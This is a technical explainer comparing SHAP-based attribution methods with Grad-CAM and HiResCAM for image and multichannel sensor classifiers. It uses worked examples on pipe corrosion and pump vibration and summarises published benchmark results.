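DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the network's internal structure. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares each activation with its value for a reference input. DeepSHAP works backwards from the output and calculates at each step how much of the difference in output to assign to each difference in input. For simple components, such as taking the maximum of several numbers, it can calculate the Shapley values exactly. Combining these local results introduces errors because it treats the network as if it were linear, and more background data won't remove them.

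Lundberg and Lee's original version of DeepSHAP used the average input as its reference. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) corrected this by explaining each prediction relative to a set of background inputs. The SHAP documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 of them, because the error in the estimated average shrinks only with the square root of their number.

GradientSHAP, or expected gradients, uses gradients as Grad-CAM does, but takes them at many points. The software draws a random background input $x'$ and a random point on the straight line between it and the actual input $x$. It computes the gradient there and multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs. innsight's *Expected Gradients*, the documentation of a package for the statistics language R, gives the average over many such draws as

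$$\phi_i\approx\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the position on the line. If vibration is 8 mm/s in the alarm and 2 mm/s in the background input, and the gradient at the chosen point is 0.05, that draw contributes 6 × 0.05 = 0.30. Sampling along the line helps when the output is close to its maximum and the gradient at the input itself has shrunk almost to zero.

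The result is an approximation even in theory, because it comes from an extension of Shapley values to games with infinitely many players. *GradientShap*, the Captum library's version, adds random noise to the input, and its values count as SHAP values only under the assumption that features are independent and their effects are additive. The SHAP library draws 200 samples by default, and with so few, the attributions may not add up exactly.

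The partition explainer was designed around groups of features, which makes it practical for images. It arranges the features in a tree that starts with the whole image and splits it into two parts, then splits each part again, down to single pixels. The software first divides the credit between the two largest parts and then divides each part's credit among its subdivisions. The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to groups. According to the SHAP documentation, the time for an exact calculation with a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of features. For an image of 50,176 pixels, that square is about 2.5 billion, so in practice the software stops after a set number of evaluations and leaves the remaining blocks undivided.

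The tree affects how SHAP divides the prediction. According to ShapBPT's *Theory and intuition*, SHAP's standard tree cuts an image along horizontal and vertical lines, regardless of what the picture shows. A cut can run through the middle of a crack and put its halves in separate groups. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) instead merge neighbouring pixels into regions that follow the image content, because they found that trees that ignore it converge slowly. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that common ways of segmenting images, including straight cuts, violate consistency properties that a hierarchy should have.

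If a plant needs an explanation within a fraction of a second, a developer can train a second network to predict the attributions. FastSHAP, one such method, moves most of the computation to training, but the quality of its attributions depends on that network. A vision transformer already divides an image into patches, which can serve as the groups of pixels. *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, a software example from shapiq, treats each patch as a player and masks patches to see how the prediction changes, so the developer doesn't have to choose a layer as with Grad-CAM.

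### Reading an image result

A SHAP result for a photograph usually consists of coloured superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels that the software treats as one feature. A superpixel is red if its real content gave a higher output for the chosen class, on average, than a blurred or filled-in replacement, and blue if it gave a lower output.

Suppose an inspection camera photographs a pipe and a classifier gives "corrosion" a score of 0.70. With the whole picture blurred, the score is 0.10. Four superpixels receive the following attributions:

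| Region | Attribution | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Weld | +0.50 | Strong red |
| Underside of the pipe | +0.20 | Light red |
| Painted bracket | −0.15 | Light blue |
| Wall behind the pipe | +0.05 | Faint red |

The SHAP values add up to 0.60, and adding the base value of 0.10 gives the score of 0.70. The bracket lowered the corrosion score, which would be useful information for an inspector who knew that rust often starts underneath it.

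SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer* applies the method to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network identifies a bird as an American egret, with crane, heron and flamingo as the next most probable classes, and the software draws a separate map for each of the four. The egret map shows red superpixels on the neck. According to the accompanying text, the "bump" there causes the network to choose egret. The map supports the weaker claim that the neck region raised the egret output compared with a filled-in version of it.

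The map's level of detail depends on how long the software runs. The example explains two photographs with 100 evaluations and then with 5,000, and the second run produces a finer map. The runs took about 10 and 17 seconds, according to the progress displays, but these times are not directly comparable because the second run also used a faster masking method.

A reader also needs to know which output SHAP is dividing. If the developer gives SHAP the classifier's probabilities rather than its class scores, a region can turn red because it lowered the score of another class. The library can convert probabilities to log-odds, where effects add up more naturally, but an attribution of 0.45 on that scale does not mean a change of 45 percentage points in probability.

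### Totals and negative evidence

Grad-CAM's values usually do not add up to a matching total, and its heatmap does not show negative evidence. In the pipe example, it would at best colour the bracket the same blue as a region with no influence. Blue therefore means "little or no positive evidence" in a typical Grad-CAM heatmap but "evidence against" in a SHAP image. A control room that displayed both would need to make this difference obvious.

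The matching total is useful, but it is weak evidence that the individual attributions are right. In the three-sensor alarm, giving all 0.70 to pressure would also produce the correct total, although the classifier ignores pressure. Software can also force the total to match after estimating the attributions. Chen and colleagues describe a correction that does this by spreading any shortfall equally over all features. The correction brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values overall, but a correct sum then doesn't show that the software used enough samples.

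SHAP also takes far more computation than Grad-CAM. The developer chooses the background data, the grouping of inputs and the approximation method instead of a layer. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how the software removed features, which background data it used and how it estimated the values. For sampling methods, they also recommend showing evidence of convergence, because the estimates can look stable while the ranking of the features is still changing.

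## What changes when the input is a multichannel signal?

A photograph has two spatial axes, and neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. A multichannel signal has a time axis and a list of sensors, often in an arbitrary order. An explanation therefore has to show when the evidence occurred and which sensor recorded it.

Suppose a cooling-water pump has ten vibration sensors, a temperature sensor and a flow meter. Each delivers 1,024 samples per second, and a convolutional network classifies each second of data. The network's input is a grid of 12 channels by 1,024 samples, or 12,288 numbers.

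### Grad-CAM in one dimension

For a signal, a feature map is a row of activations, so Grad-CAM's two formulas are the same as for images except that they use one position index instead of two. The heatmap has one value for each position in time and no separate values for the channels.

The channels merge in the first layer. An ordinary one-dimensional filter spans all 12 channels and slides only along time. Leaving aside a constant, it computes at each position $t$

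$$h_t=\sum_{d=1}^{12}\sum_{s}w_{d,s}\,x_{d,t+s}$$

where $x_{d,t+s}$ is the reading of channel $d$ at a distance of $s$ samples from $t$, and $w_{d,s}$ is the filter's weight for it. If channel 3 contributes 2 to the sum and channel 9 contributes 1, the result is 3, and it would still be 3 if the contributions were the other way round. Other filters weight the channels differently, so the network as a whole may still distinguish the sensors. But a position in a feature map now stands only for a moment.

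Many networks also shorten the signal. Five layers that each halve its length reduce 1,024 positions to 32, so each cell of the heatmap covers 32 samples, or about 31 milliseconds. If the software stretches this row over the 12 traces, the same vertical bands run through all of them. *dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect with motion-sensor recordings of badminton strokes. CAM marks one time window across all the sensors, so a viewer can't tell which aspect of the movement separated a smash from a clear.

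### Ways to recover the channel

A developer can make the filters slide along each channel separately. The feature maps then keep 12 rows, and the heatmap becomes a grid of 12 by 32 cells, but no filter compares two sensors. On 23 public datasets, Boniol and colleagues found that this change lowered the average accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 75.8% to 70.1%, and that of ResNet, a deeper type of network, from 76.6% to 74.7%.

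These averages don't show a more serious failure, which appeared on artificial datasets that Boniol and colleagues built by planting short patterns in longer signals. In one kind, the class depended on whether two channels contained the patterns. In the other, both classes contained patterns, and the class depended on whether two of them occurred at the same time. With ten channels, the ResNet with separate filters classified the first kind perfectly but got only 53% right on the second, where guessing would give 50%. Such a network would miss a pump fault that shows up only as a simultaneous change in two sensors.

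Their own method, dCAM, lets the filters span all channels but gives the network several copies of the signal with the channels in different orders. After training, dCAM shuffles the channels many more times (100 in the experiments) and computes a map for each order. If the map's value at some moment changes a lot as one channel moves through the order, dCAM treats that channel as important at that moment. The table gives the scores for locating the planted patterns with ten channels, using ResNet and one of the two source datasets. A score of 1 would mean the map ranked every planted sample above all others.

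| | Patterns in individual channels | Patterns that coincide across channels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters per channel | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| dCAM | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Random map | 0.02 | 0.021 |

dCAM handles both cases, but it is much less precise where separate filters would have been enough. With 100 channels and coinciding patterns it scored 0.004, close to chance, and the network itself was right only 56% of the time. The work for each filter also grows with the square of the number of channels. One by-product is useful in practice: if the network misclassifies many of the shuffled copies, the explanation is probably poor.

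Another option is to treat the 12 by 1,024 grid as an image and use small two-dimensional filters. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, found that attribution maps separated informative from uninformative channels better with an image-style network than with one designed for time series. They warn that this is not a recommendation to treat time series as images, because the model often performs worse. Small filters also combine only adjacent channels, so the order in which an engineer listed the sensors affects what the network learns easily. If the network halves the rows as well as the columns, two halvings reduce 12 rows to three, and each cell again covers four sensors.

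A spectrogram turns one channel into an image of time against frequency by cutting the signal into short pieces and calculating the strength of each frequency in each piece. Grad-CAM can then mark a frequency range as well as a moment. Longer pieces separate frequencies better but blur the timing. At 1,024 samples per second, pieces of 64 samples last 63 milliseconds and give frequency steps of 16 Hz, while pieces of 256 samples last 250 milliseconds and give steps of 4 Hz. An ordinary spectrogram also discards phase, so small delays between sensors are lost. Using spectrograms does not by itself let Grad-CAM identify which channel mattered, because a network that takes 12 spectrograms as 12 input channels adds them together in its first layer, as it does with raw signals.

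### Grouping the inputs for SHAP

SHAP can in principle give every sample of every channel its own value, but 12,288 players are too many. KernelSHAP's default setting would allow 26,624 evaluations, little more than two per player. Developers therefore group the inputs. Dividing the second into 16 windows of 64 samples gives 12 × 16 = 192 players, each of which is one channel during one window. The default then allows 2,432 evaluations, or about 13 per player. Coarser groups permit an exact calculation, because 12 whole channels have only 4,096 subsets and 16 windows covering all channels have 65,536.

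The placement of window boundaries affects the SHAP values. Suppose a burst of 20 samples raises the score by 0.4, and either half alone would raise it by the same amount. If the burst lies within one window, that window receives 0.4. If a boundary splits it in half, the two windows receive 0.2 each. The burst then looks half as influential only because it began a few milliseconds later. Longer windows make such splits rarer but give less precise timing.

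*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways of placing the window boundaries, using five datasets and four classifiers. Seven of them try to place the boundaries at natural breaks in the signal. The eighth, equal windows, usually did as well or better and requires no computation. The paper also concludes that the number of windows matters more than how they are placed, although its results mainly compare placement methods and replacement values.

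Unequal windows cause a further problem when software colours individual samples. Suppose a window of 256 samples has a value of 0.4 and one of 16 samples has a value of 0.2. If every sample gets its window's value, samples in the long window look twice as important as those in the short one. Dividing each window's value by its length instead gives about 0.0016 per sample in the long window and 0.0125 in the short one, which makes the short window stand out. Papadeas and colleagues recommend this division because it keeps the total correct, and it improved their test scores in most cases. It makes practically no difference when the windows are equal in length.

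### What replaces a missing window

The replacement value can matter more than the boundaries. Suppose the score rises by 0.01 for every degree on the temperature channel, which reads 70 °C during an alarm. If SHAP replaces the reading with zero, it attributes 0.70 of the score to temperature. If it uses the average of normal operation, 60 °C, it attributes 0.10, and if it uses only normal periods with the same load, which average 68 °C, it attributes 0.02. Zero is the default in some software, including Captum, but makes sense only if zero is an ordinary value for that channel, as it is when the developer has first rescaled each channel to have an average of zero.

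Averaging many vibration recordings sample by sample produces an almost flat line, because their peaks fall at different moments. If this average replaces part of a signal, the pump appears to stop vibrating for a sixteenth of a second, which does not happen in a running pump. Using real recordings of normal operation avoids this, but inserting 64 samples from one recording into another can create a jump at each seam, which the classifier may treat as the knock of a damaged bearing. With 100 background recordings, 2,432 evaluations also require 243,200 runs of the model.

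Papadeas and colleagues found little difference between zeros and sample-by-sample averages in most cases. Where the difference was large, the average usually did better. In a preliminary test, random samples from the training data improved the results marginally but required much more computation. Their data came from gestures, eye movements, an exercise and the brightness of stars, so the results may not apply to rotating machinery.

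### Versions of SHAP for time series

TimeSHAP adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent networks. It can explain time steps, channels or combinations of both, and it saves computation by grouping older steps under a single attribution. WindowSHAP groups consecutive samples into windows, which may be fixed, overlapping or progressively subdivided where attributions are large.

More recent methods derive the groups from the data. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) first measures the dependence between each pair of channels and uses it to sort the channels into groups. It then cuts the signal into segments wherever a group's behaviour changes. Each player is one group of channels during one segment. If the pump's 12 channels formed four groups with five segments each, there would be 20 players instead of 192. Removing related sensors together avoids some of the impossible combinations that correlated sensors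 otherwise produce. However, the method can't identify which sensor within a group mattered, and it still fills the gaps with average values.

*ShapeX* (2025) learns short, characteristic shapes called shapelets, finds the parts of a signal that match them, and calculates Shapley values for those parts. This suits a fault with a recognisable waveform, because the signal is divided around the event rather than at fixed time intervals. But the method is designed for a single channel, so it doesn't show which of the 12 sensors mattered.

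If a live display explains a one-second window of data every quarter of a second, the same burst appears in about four successive explanations. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) reports that saliency maps can be inconsistent across overlapping windows. An operator might therefore see a burst marked red in one explanation and unmarked in the next, although the recorded burst is the same.

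### Evidence that is hard to see

People can see whether the red patch on a heatmap covers a dog, but Ismail and colleagues point out that they can't judge multichannel time series this way. A raw vibration trace looks much like noise to most people, and even specialists often prefer to examine its frequencies.

Explanations of some signals are easier to interpret. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise a heart condition, right bundle branch block, from electrocardiograms. One method of estimating Shapley values marked a compact part of the signal that matched a feature cardiologists look for. It also indicated that the network relied almost entirely on one of the recorded leads, although doctors also use others. Cardiologists could make this comparison because they already had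 an agreed list of shapes and their meanings, which an operator looking at a highlighted stretch of a vibration signal seldom has.

Some evidence isn't tied to a particular time. Suppose a healthy pump vibrates at 100 Hz and a faulty one at 120 Hz, each throughout a one-second recording. No moment is more informative than another, so an accurate heatmap would be the same colour throughout. Scaling the heatmap would then turn small accidental differences into vivid bands.

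Delays between channels are just as hard to show. Suppose a pressure wave that starts at the inlet reaches sensor 1 five milliseconds before sensor 2, and one that starts at the outlet reaches them in the opposite order. Five milliseconds is about five samples, and each Grad-CAM cell covers 32, so both waves can produce the same red cell. SHAP with 192 players could mark the same two windows in both cases, because its values don't describe the order of events inside a window. The same problem arises when the class depends on phase, such as whether two bearings move in step or in opposition.

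*What about the Latent Space?* tested common saliency methods on artificial data in which the informative pattern was a latent property of the signal rather than located in particular time steps. The methods did not produce interpretable maps. The paper reports similar experiments on a real predictive-maintenance dataset. As a possible remedy, SHAP could treat each frequency band of each channel as a player and remove it with a filter, without retraining the classifier. With eight bands per channel, the pump would have 96 players. The result would show which frequencies mattered, but not when they mattered.

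### Benchmarks with known evidence

Since people can't easily judge the maps, Ismail and colleagues made synthetic data and chose which values would distinguish the classes. They generated series with 50 channels and 50 time steps from seven kinds of random process. In most of the datasets, they added 1 to a block of values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained recurrent networks, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and reported results only for models with an accuracy above 95%. They compared ten attribution methods, including GradientSHAP, DeepSHAP and Shapley value sampling, which averages contributions over randomly chosen orders of the inputs.

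The methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every channel at those steps. This resembles the failure of one-dimensional Grad-CAM, even though these methods calculate a separate value for each channel. A SHAP display with 12 coloured rows may therefore look more informative about the sensors than it is. Ismail and colleagues got readable maps when they rearranged the same data into a single channel, but they describe the exact cause as an open question.

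Their partial remedy first blanks out one time step at a time and measures how much the whole map changes. Then, at the time steps that matter most, it does the same for one channel at a time and multiplies the two measurements. With simple gradients, this raised a combined score for precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 when the planted block stayed in one place, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. For the pump, the first stage alone would require 1,024 extra maps.

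Turbé and colleagues object that a network might use only part of a planted block, or something outside it, in which case a faithful map would get a poor score. Ismail and colleagues partly allowed for this by also measuring how accuracy fell when they masked the inputs each map highlighted. Turbé and colleagues instead scored each map by replacing its highest-ranked samples with noise and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. Unfamiliar noise could lower the probability by itself, so they also trained the networks on signals with random stretches, up to 80% of the total, replaced by noise.

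Six methods were tested on three types of network. These scores are for the convolutional network, and higher is better. FordA is a collection of engine-noise recordings.

| Method | Artificial data | FordA | Electrocardiograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.757 | 0.499 | 0.341 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.717 | 0.487 | 0.465 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.673 | 0.419 | 0.357 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.335 | 0.247 | 0.025 |
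| Random ranking | 0.312 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

KernelSHAP barely beat a random ranking on two datasets and did worse on the third. It may have had too few samples for so many separate inputs, which is a good reason to group the inputs. Shapley value sampling did best in most comparisons but was the slowest of the six methods.

The order of the attributions was more reliable than their sizes. Turbé and colleagues warn that a sample with an attribution of 0.1 might not account for 10% of the prediction, although it probably matters more than one with 0.05. Attributions differ from actual contributions partly because of how Shapley's rule splits joint effects.

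Later studies have not settled which method is best. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) proposes measuring how much the fall in score varies from one sample to the next, since a good average can hide bad explanations of individual alarms. *TimeX++* (2024) shows maps for artificial signals in which rising and falling stretches determine the class. One established method marked areas that were too large, and another often found only one or two of the stretches. The paper's own method matched the stretches best, but its developers chose the few examples shown.

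Papadeas and colleagues found that Turbé's test gave unstable results for classifiers that had not been trained on noisy signals. For a network that classified stars by their brightness over time, SHAP scored better with zeros as its replacement value when the test overwrote samples with the overall average, but better with averages when the test used a local average. A plant therefore can't assume that the test will rank explanations reliably for a classifier it already has.

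### A direct comparison on human movement

Neither Ismail and colleagues nor Turbé and colleagues tested Grad-CAM. *Choose Your Explanation* (Tempel, Groos and colleagues, 2024) compared it with DeepSHAP on recordings of human movement. The inputs were the positions of body points, such as knees and shoulders, and quantities derived from them, such as velocity. Both networks were graph convolutional networks, which combine information from connected body points. One recognised everyday actions from 19 points, and the other assessed the risk of cerebral palsy in filmed infants from 29 points.

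To test the explanations, Tempel and colleagues altered the network's internal connections for the body points that each method ranked highest. Both methods did better than random choice. For all three actions tested, disturbing Grad-CAM's points lowered accuracy more overall. Disturbing SHAP's first few points lowered it at least as much, but accuracy stopped falling after about six points for "pick up" and four for "put on a shoe". For the infants, disturbing Grad-CAM's points caused a sharp drop, particularly after the fourth, while disturbing SHAP's caused a steady decline.

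Grad-CAM did well on the infant data only when it was computed from a suitable layer. A layer that weights whole video frames gave erratic results, because it activated all the body points together whenever a moment was important. Like a one-dimensional heatmap of the pump, the map showed which moments were important but little about which body points were. Earlier layers, where the network still processed position and velocity separately, did not help. Their Grad-CAM values had almost no correlation with those from the reference layer near the output.

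Tempel and colleagues acknowledge that their test may favour Grad-CAM. The test disturbs connections inside the network, which is close to what Grad-CAM measures, whereas SHAP explains the effect of the inputs relative to background data. They also averaged the importance of each body point over time, which could hide a brief but decisive movement. The result therefore doesn't establish that Grad-CAM would identify the right sensor on a pump.

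They suggest using the methods together, with SHAP for the "why" and Grad-CAM for the "where". This seems too generous to SHAP, since its attributions don't explain the "why" either. The two methods also ranked the body points differently, and an operator couldn't know which ranking to believe. They differ more clearly in speed. Grad-CAM took 0.35 hours on the infant data, while SHAP took 3.25 hours for one batch of 20 background examples. The full set of 100 needed five batches, or roughly 16 hours.

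## When does Grad-CAM highlight the wrong place?

Grad-CAM's averaging step can colour a region that counted against the prediction. The worked example with two feature maps contains such a region. Instead of giving each map one averaged weight, multiply every activation by its own gradient and then add the two maps:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, activation × gradient | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
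| Map 2, activation × gradient | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Grad-CAM's sum | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

Grad-CAM marked the bottom right corner as strongly as the top left, but in the new calculation the bottom right is the strongest evidence against the class. Grad-CAM makes this error because it applies a single weight of 0.2 to all of map 1, and only the large gradient in the top left makes that weight positive.

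The cell-by-cell product is the basis of HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement for Grad-CAM:

$$H^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k\right)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each gradient multiplies the activation at the same position. The other symbols are the same as in Grad-CAM's formulas.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows the locations that raised the class score if two conditions hold. The network must end in a single fully connected layer, and the map must come from the last convolutional layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of activations plus a constant $b^c$:

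$$y^c=b^c+\sum_k\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}^{c,k}A_{ij}^k$$

The gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight $w_{ij}^{c,k}$. Before ReLU, each HiResCAM cell is therefore the total of this sum's terms at that position. If the worked example came from such a network, HiResCAM's cells would add up to 1.3, the score without the constant, whereas Grad-CAM's cells add up to 0.5.

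The proof doesn't cover networks with several fully connected layers, or maps from earlier layers. In those cases, a gradient describes only the effect of a small change. Draelos and Carin know of no gradient-based method that gives class-specific maps with this guarantee for every network. For sensitive applications, they therefore recommend choosing a network that meets the proof's conditions.

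They compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using altered versions of two image networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. The average distance between Grad-CAM's map and the locations the network actually used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, where 0 is a perfect match. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, but this follows from the proof and is not an independent finding.

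Crowd workers then compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced each. They more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be larger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18. For dogs, for example, 53% of answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 26% favoured HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps therefore usually looked more plausible despite being less faithful, and an expert choosing between the two by eye might well choose wrongly.

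The error can also make a sound model look faulty. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only Grad-CAM's maps might have rejected a network that was correctly relying on the lungs.

### Networks where the two methods agree

Draelos and Carin had to alter their networks to show a difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. The standard ResNet and DenseNet end with the pooling and single output layer that CAM requires, so averaging the gradients changes nothing and both methods produce the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer.

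Recent studies have also found little difference between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested several explanation methods on 5,000 photographs. The two methods' maps overlapped with the objects exactly as much as each other and scored almost identically when the researchers removed the highlighted pixels. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which turns malicious software into images, found negligible differences between the two maps and continued with Grad-CAM alone. It predicts larger differences at intermediate layers.

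Face-recognition networks usually skip the pooling step to preserve the position of each feature. Zhang and Günther compared Grad-CAM with a cell-by-cell variant on three such networks, under eight conditions that included sunglasses, scarves and distant cameras. In every case, removing the pixels marked by the variant reduced recognition more than removing those marked by Grad-CAM, and restoring them brought it back faster. With sunglasses and the deepest network, the restoration score was 90.1 for the variant and 77.9 for Grad-CAM.

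An engineer can therefore tell from a network's design whether averaging is a problem. A vibration classifier avoids the problem at its last convolutional layer if it pools each feature map just before a single output layer, but not if it joins the feature maps into one long list and passes that list through several dense layers.

### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated the error in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by building a network that could not use the bottom of a photograph. They started from VGG16, an image network with several fully connected layers, and removed its last pooling step so that the final feature maps had 14 rows. They then set every weight between the lower nine rows and the next layer to zero and kept it there during training.

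Cells just above the cut still receive some information from below it, so the strip with no influence is smaller than you would expect from nine rows, covering the bottom 24% of the image. The network remained usable, with the right class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of test photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same class, one above the other. They assembled the first set from photographs and produced the second with an image generator. The lower animal lay mostly in the hidden strip. For each heatmap, they calculated the strength of the part in the hidden strip as a percentage of the whole map's strength, measuring strength as the square root of the sum of the squared values.

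| Method | Pasted photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

XGrad-CAM and Eigen-CAM also marked the hidden strip. All seven methods that failed give each feature map a single weight for its whole area, so replacing gradients with masking, as Score-CAM does, doesn't solve the problem.

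A uniform map would score about 49 on this measure, so Grad-CAM favoured the visible part. The figures are averages of strength and don't give the share of pictures affected. Grad-CAM's results also varied widely from picture to picture. The pictures were a hard test, because filters that respond to the upper animal will usually respond to a second animal of the same class.

The paper also proves a theorem about a simpler network, with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one layer of weights. All the weights are random, as they are before training, except that those connected to the lower half are zero. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position satisfies

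$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}]\ge\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\,\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert m\rVert$$

$V$ is the number of filters, $hw$ and $h'w'$ are the numbers of positions in a feature map before and after pooling, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random weights. $m$ is the image patch under the position, and $\lVert m\rVert$ is large if the patch is bright. The right-hand side doesn't depend on whether the network can use the patch, so any patch that isn't black has a positive expected value, even in the hidden half.

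The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because ReLU sets negative values to zero, so even sums that are negative as often as positive have a positive average after ReLU. The result also concerns an untrained network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite theoretical work in which some networks stay close to their starting weights during training, but the experiment with the trained network is better evidence for practice.

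### Several objects of one class

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) independently confirmed the problem on other networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each its own output layer, so the class score for one photograph could not depend on the other three. The top left and bottom right photographs showed the same class. When they used Grad-CAM to explain the score for the top left photograph, it marked both.

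The cause is again that Grad-CAM gives each filter a single weight. A filter that responds to butterfly wings is active in both corners. Its gradients are zero in the bottom right, but their average over the grid is still positive, and Grad-CAM multiplies the entire feature map by that average. Layer-CAM, which multiplies each cell by its own weight, marked only the butterfly that affected the class score.

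Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their fully separated network is artificial. In an ordinary ResNet, both butterflies would raise the score, so marking both would be correct. But Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong place in networks whose later layers treat positions differently. Suppose such a network monitors two identical bearings through a thermal camera and bases its alarm on the left one. Grad-CAM could colour both, and a technician might open the wrong housing.

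Grad-CAM++ does not solve this problem, because it is designed to highlight every object of a class rather than only those the network used. It put more of its highlighting in the hidden strip than Grad-CAM did.

*Fusion-CAM* (2026) combines a gradient-based map with one from a family of methods that includes Score-CAM. Where the two maps agree closely, it keeps the higher value. This could remove errors that appear in only one map. But Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both marked the hidden strip, so agreement between them is poor evidence that a location mattered.

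### Cells that respond to distant pixels

HiResCAM made a different mistake in the hidden-strip experiment. It left the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only 24% was hidden. The network could use pixels in the rest of the blank area because they influenced cells higher up in the feature maps. HiResCAM's guarantee applies to those cells, but the software that maps them onto the image assumes that each cell represents the pixels directly beneath it.

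A cell's receptive field, the area of the input that can influence it, is often much larger than the block drawn on the screen. Suppose a vibration classifier has five layers, each with filters seven samples wide and each followed by a step that halves the signal's length. At 1,024 samples per second, one cell in the last layer covers 32 samples (31 milliseconds) on the display but depends on 218 samples (213 milliseconds). The burst that activated the cell could lie about 90 milliseconds outside the red band.

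*Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that in the worst case, the map may give no credit to the pixel responsible for the prediction. Networks that outline objects learn to keep each cell's content close to its position because they are trained with a label for every pixel. A classifier trained with one label per image has no such incentive.

Zhang and Günther examined how large the discrepancy is in real networks. They changed an image step by step until one cell's activation faded, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a 101-layer ResNet given a picture of a bear, some cells depended on the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In a shallower face-recognition network, the cells mostly matched the area beneath them. In two deeper ones, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. These examples come from a few pictures, and the researchers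 were promoting their own method, but the worked example of a receptive field shows why such shifts are possible.

The coarse grid adds to the problem, since a small defect shares its cell with everything around it. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026), which proposes a new variant, reports that averaging gradients produces maps that miss small or low-contrast features. It also finds drawbacks in earlier fixes. For example, averaging maps over several noisy copies of the image reduces noise but can suppress fine detail.

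Common tests may hide Grad-CAM's imprecision. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight networks. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored highest on convolutional networks and most transformers in a test of whether the highlight fell inside a box around the object. A stricter test using exact outlines showed that much of this advantage came from the box test being too easy.

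### Missing negative evidence

Like Grad-CAM, HiResCAM applies ReLU and so hides negative evidence. Some variants discard negative values earlier, which can highlight a position that lowered the score overall. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes how the methods differ. HiResCAM multiplies each feature map by its gradients, adds up the products, and then applies ReLU. Grad-CAM Elementwise applies ReLU to each product before adding them, and Layer-CAM applies it to the gradients. Suppose one filter contributes 0.5 at some position and another contributes −0.6. HiResCAM adds them to get −0.1 and leaves the cell blank, while the other two drop the −0.6 and colour the cell with a value of 0.5.

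A signed map with separate colours for positive and negative values, like SHAP's, would avoid both problems.

### Where and what

Even a heatmap without these errors shows only where the network found its evidence, not what that evidence was. For example, a red band could be correctly placed over a vibration burst even though the network had learned to recognise electrical interference from a nearby motor that happened to run during most of the recorded faults.

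Draelos and Carin mention networks that predicted horses from copyright watermarks and pneumonia from metal tokens on X-rays. A heatmap can expose such a shortcut if the clue lies away from the object, but if the watermark runs across the horse, the map looks reasonable. Likewise, if inspectors chalk a mark beside every patch of rust before photographing it, the rust and the chalk can fall in the same heatmap cell, so the map can look reasonable even if the network relies on the chalk.

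A more accurate version of Grad-CAM would still not show what the network detected at each position, because all these methods produce only one number per position. The clues to what it detected are in the separate feature maps, and they are lost when the maps are added together. A value of 2 in a cell may come from one filter that contributed 2, or from one that contributed 5 and another that contributed −3. Engineers can inspect the filters individually, but the altered ResNet-34 had 512 in its last layer, and someone would still have to work out what each one responds to.

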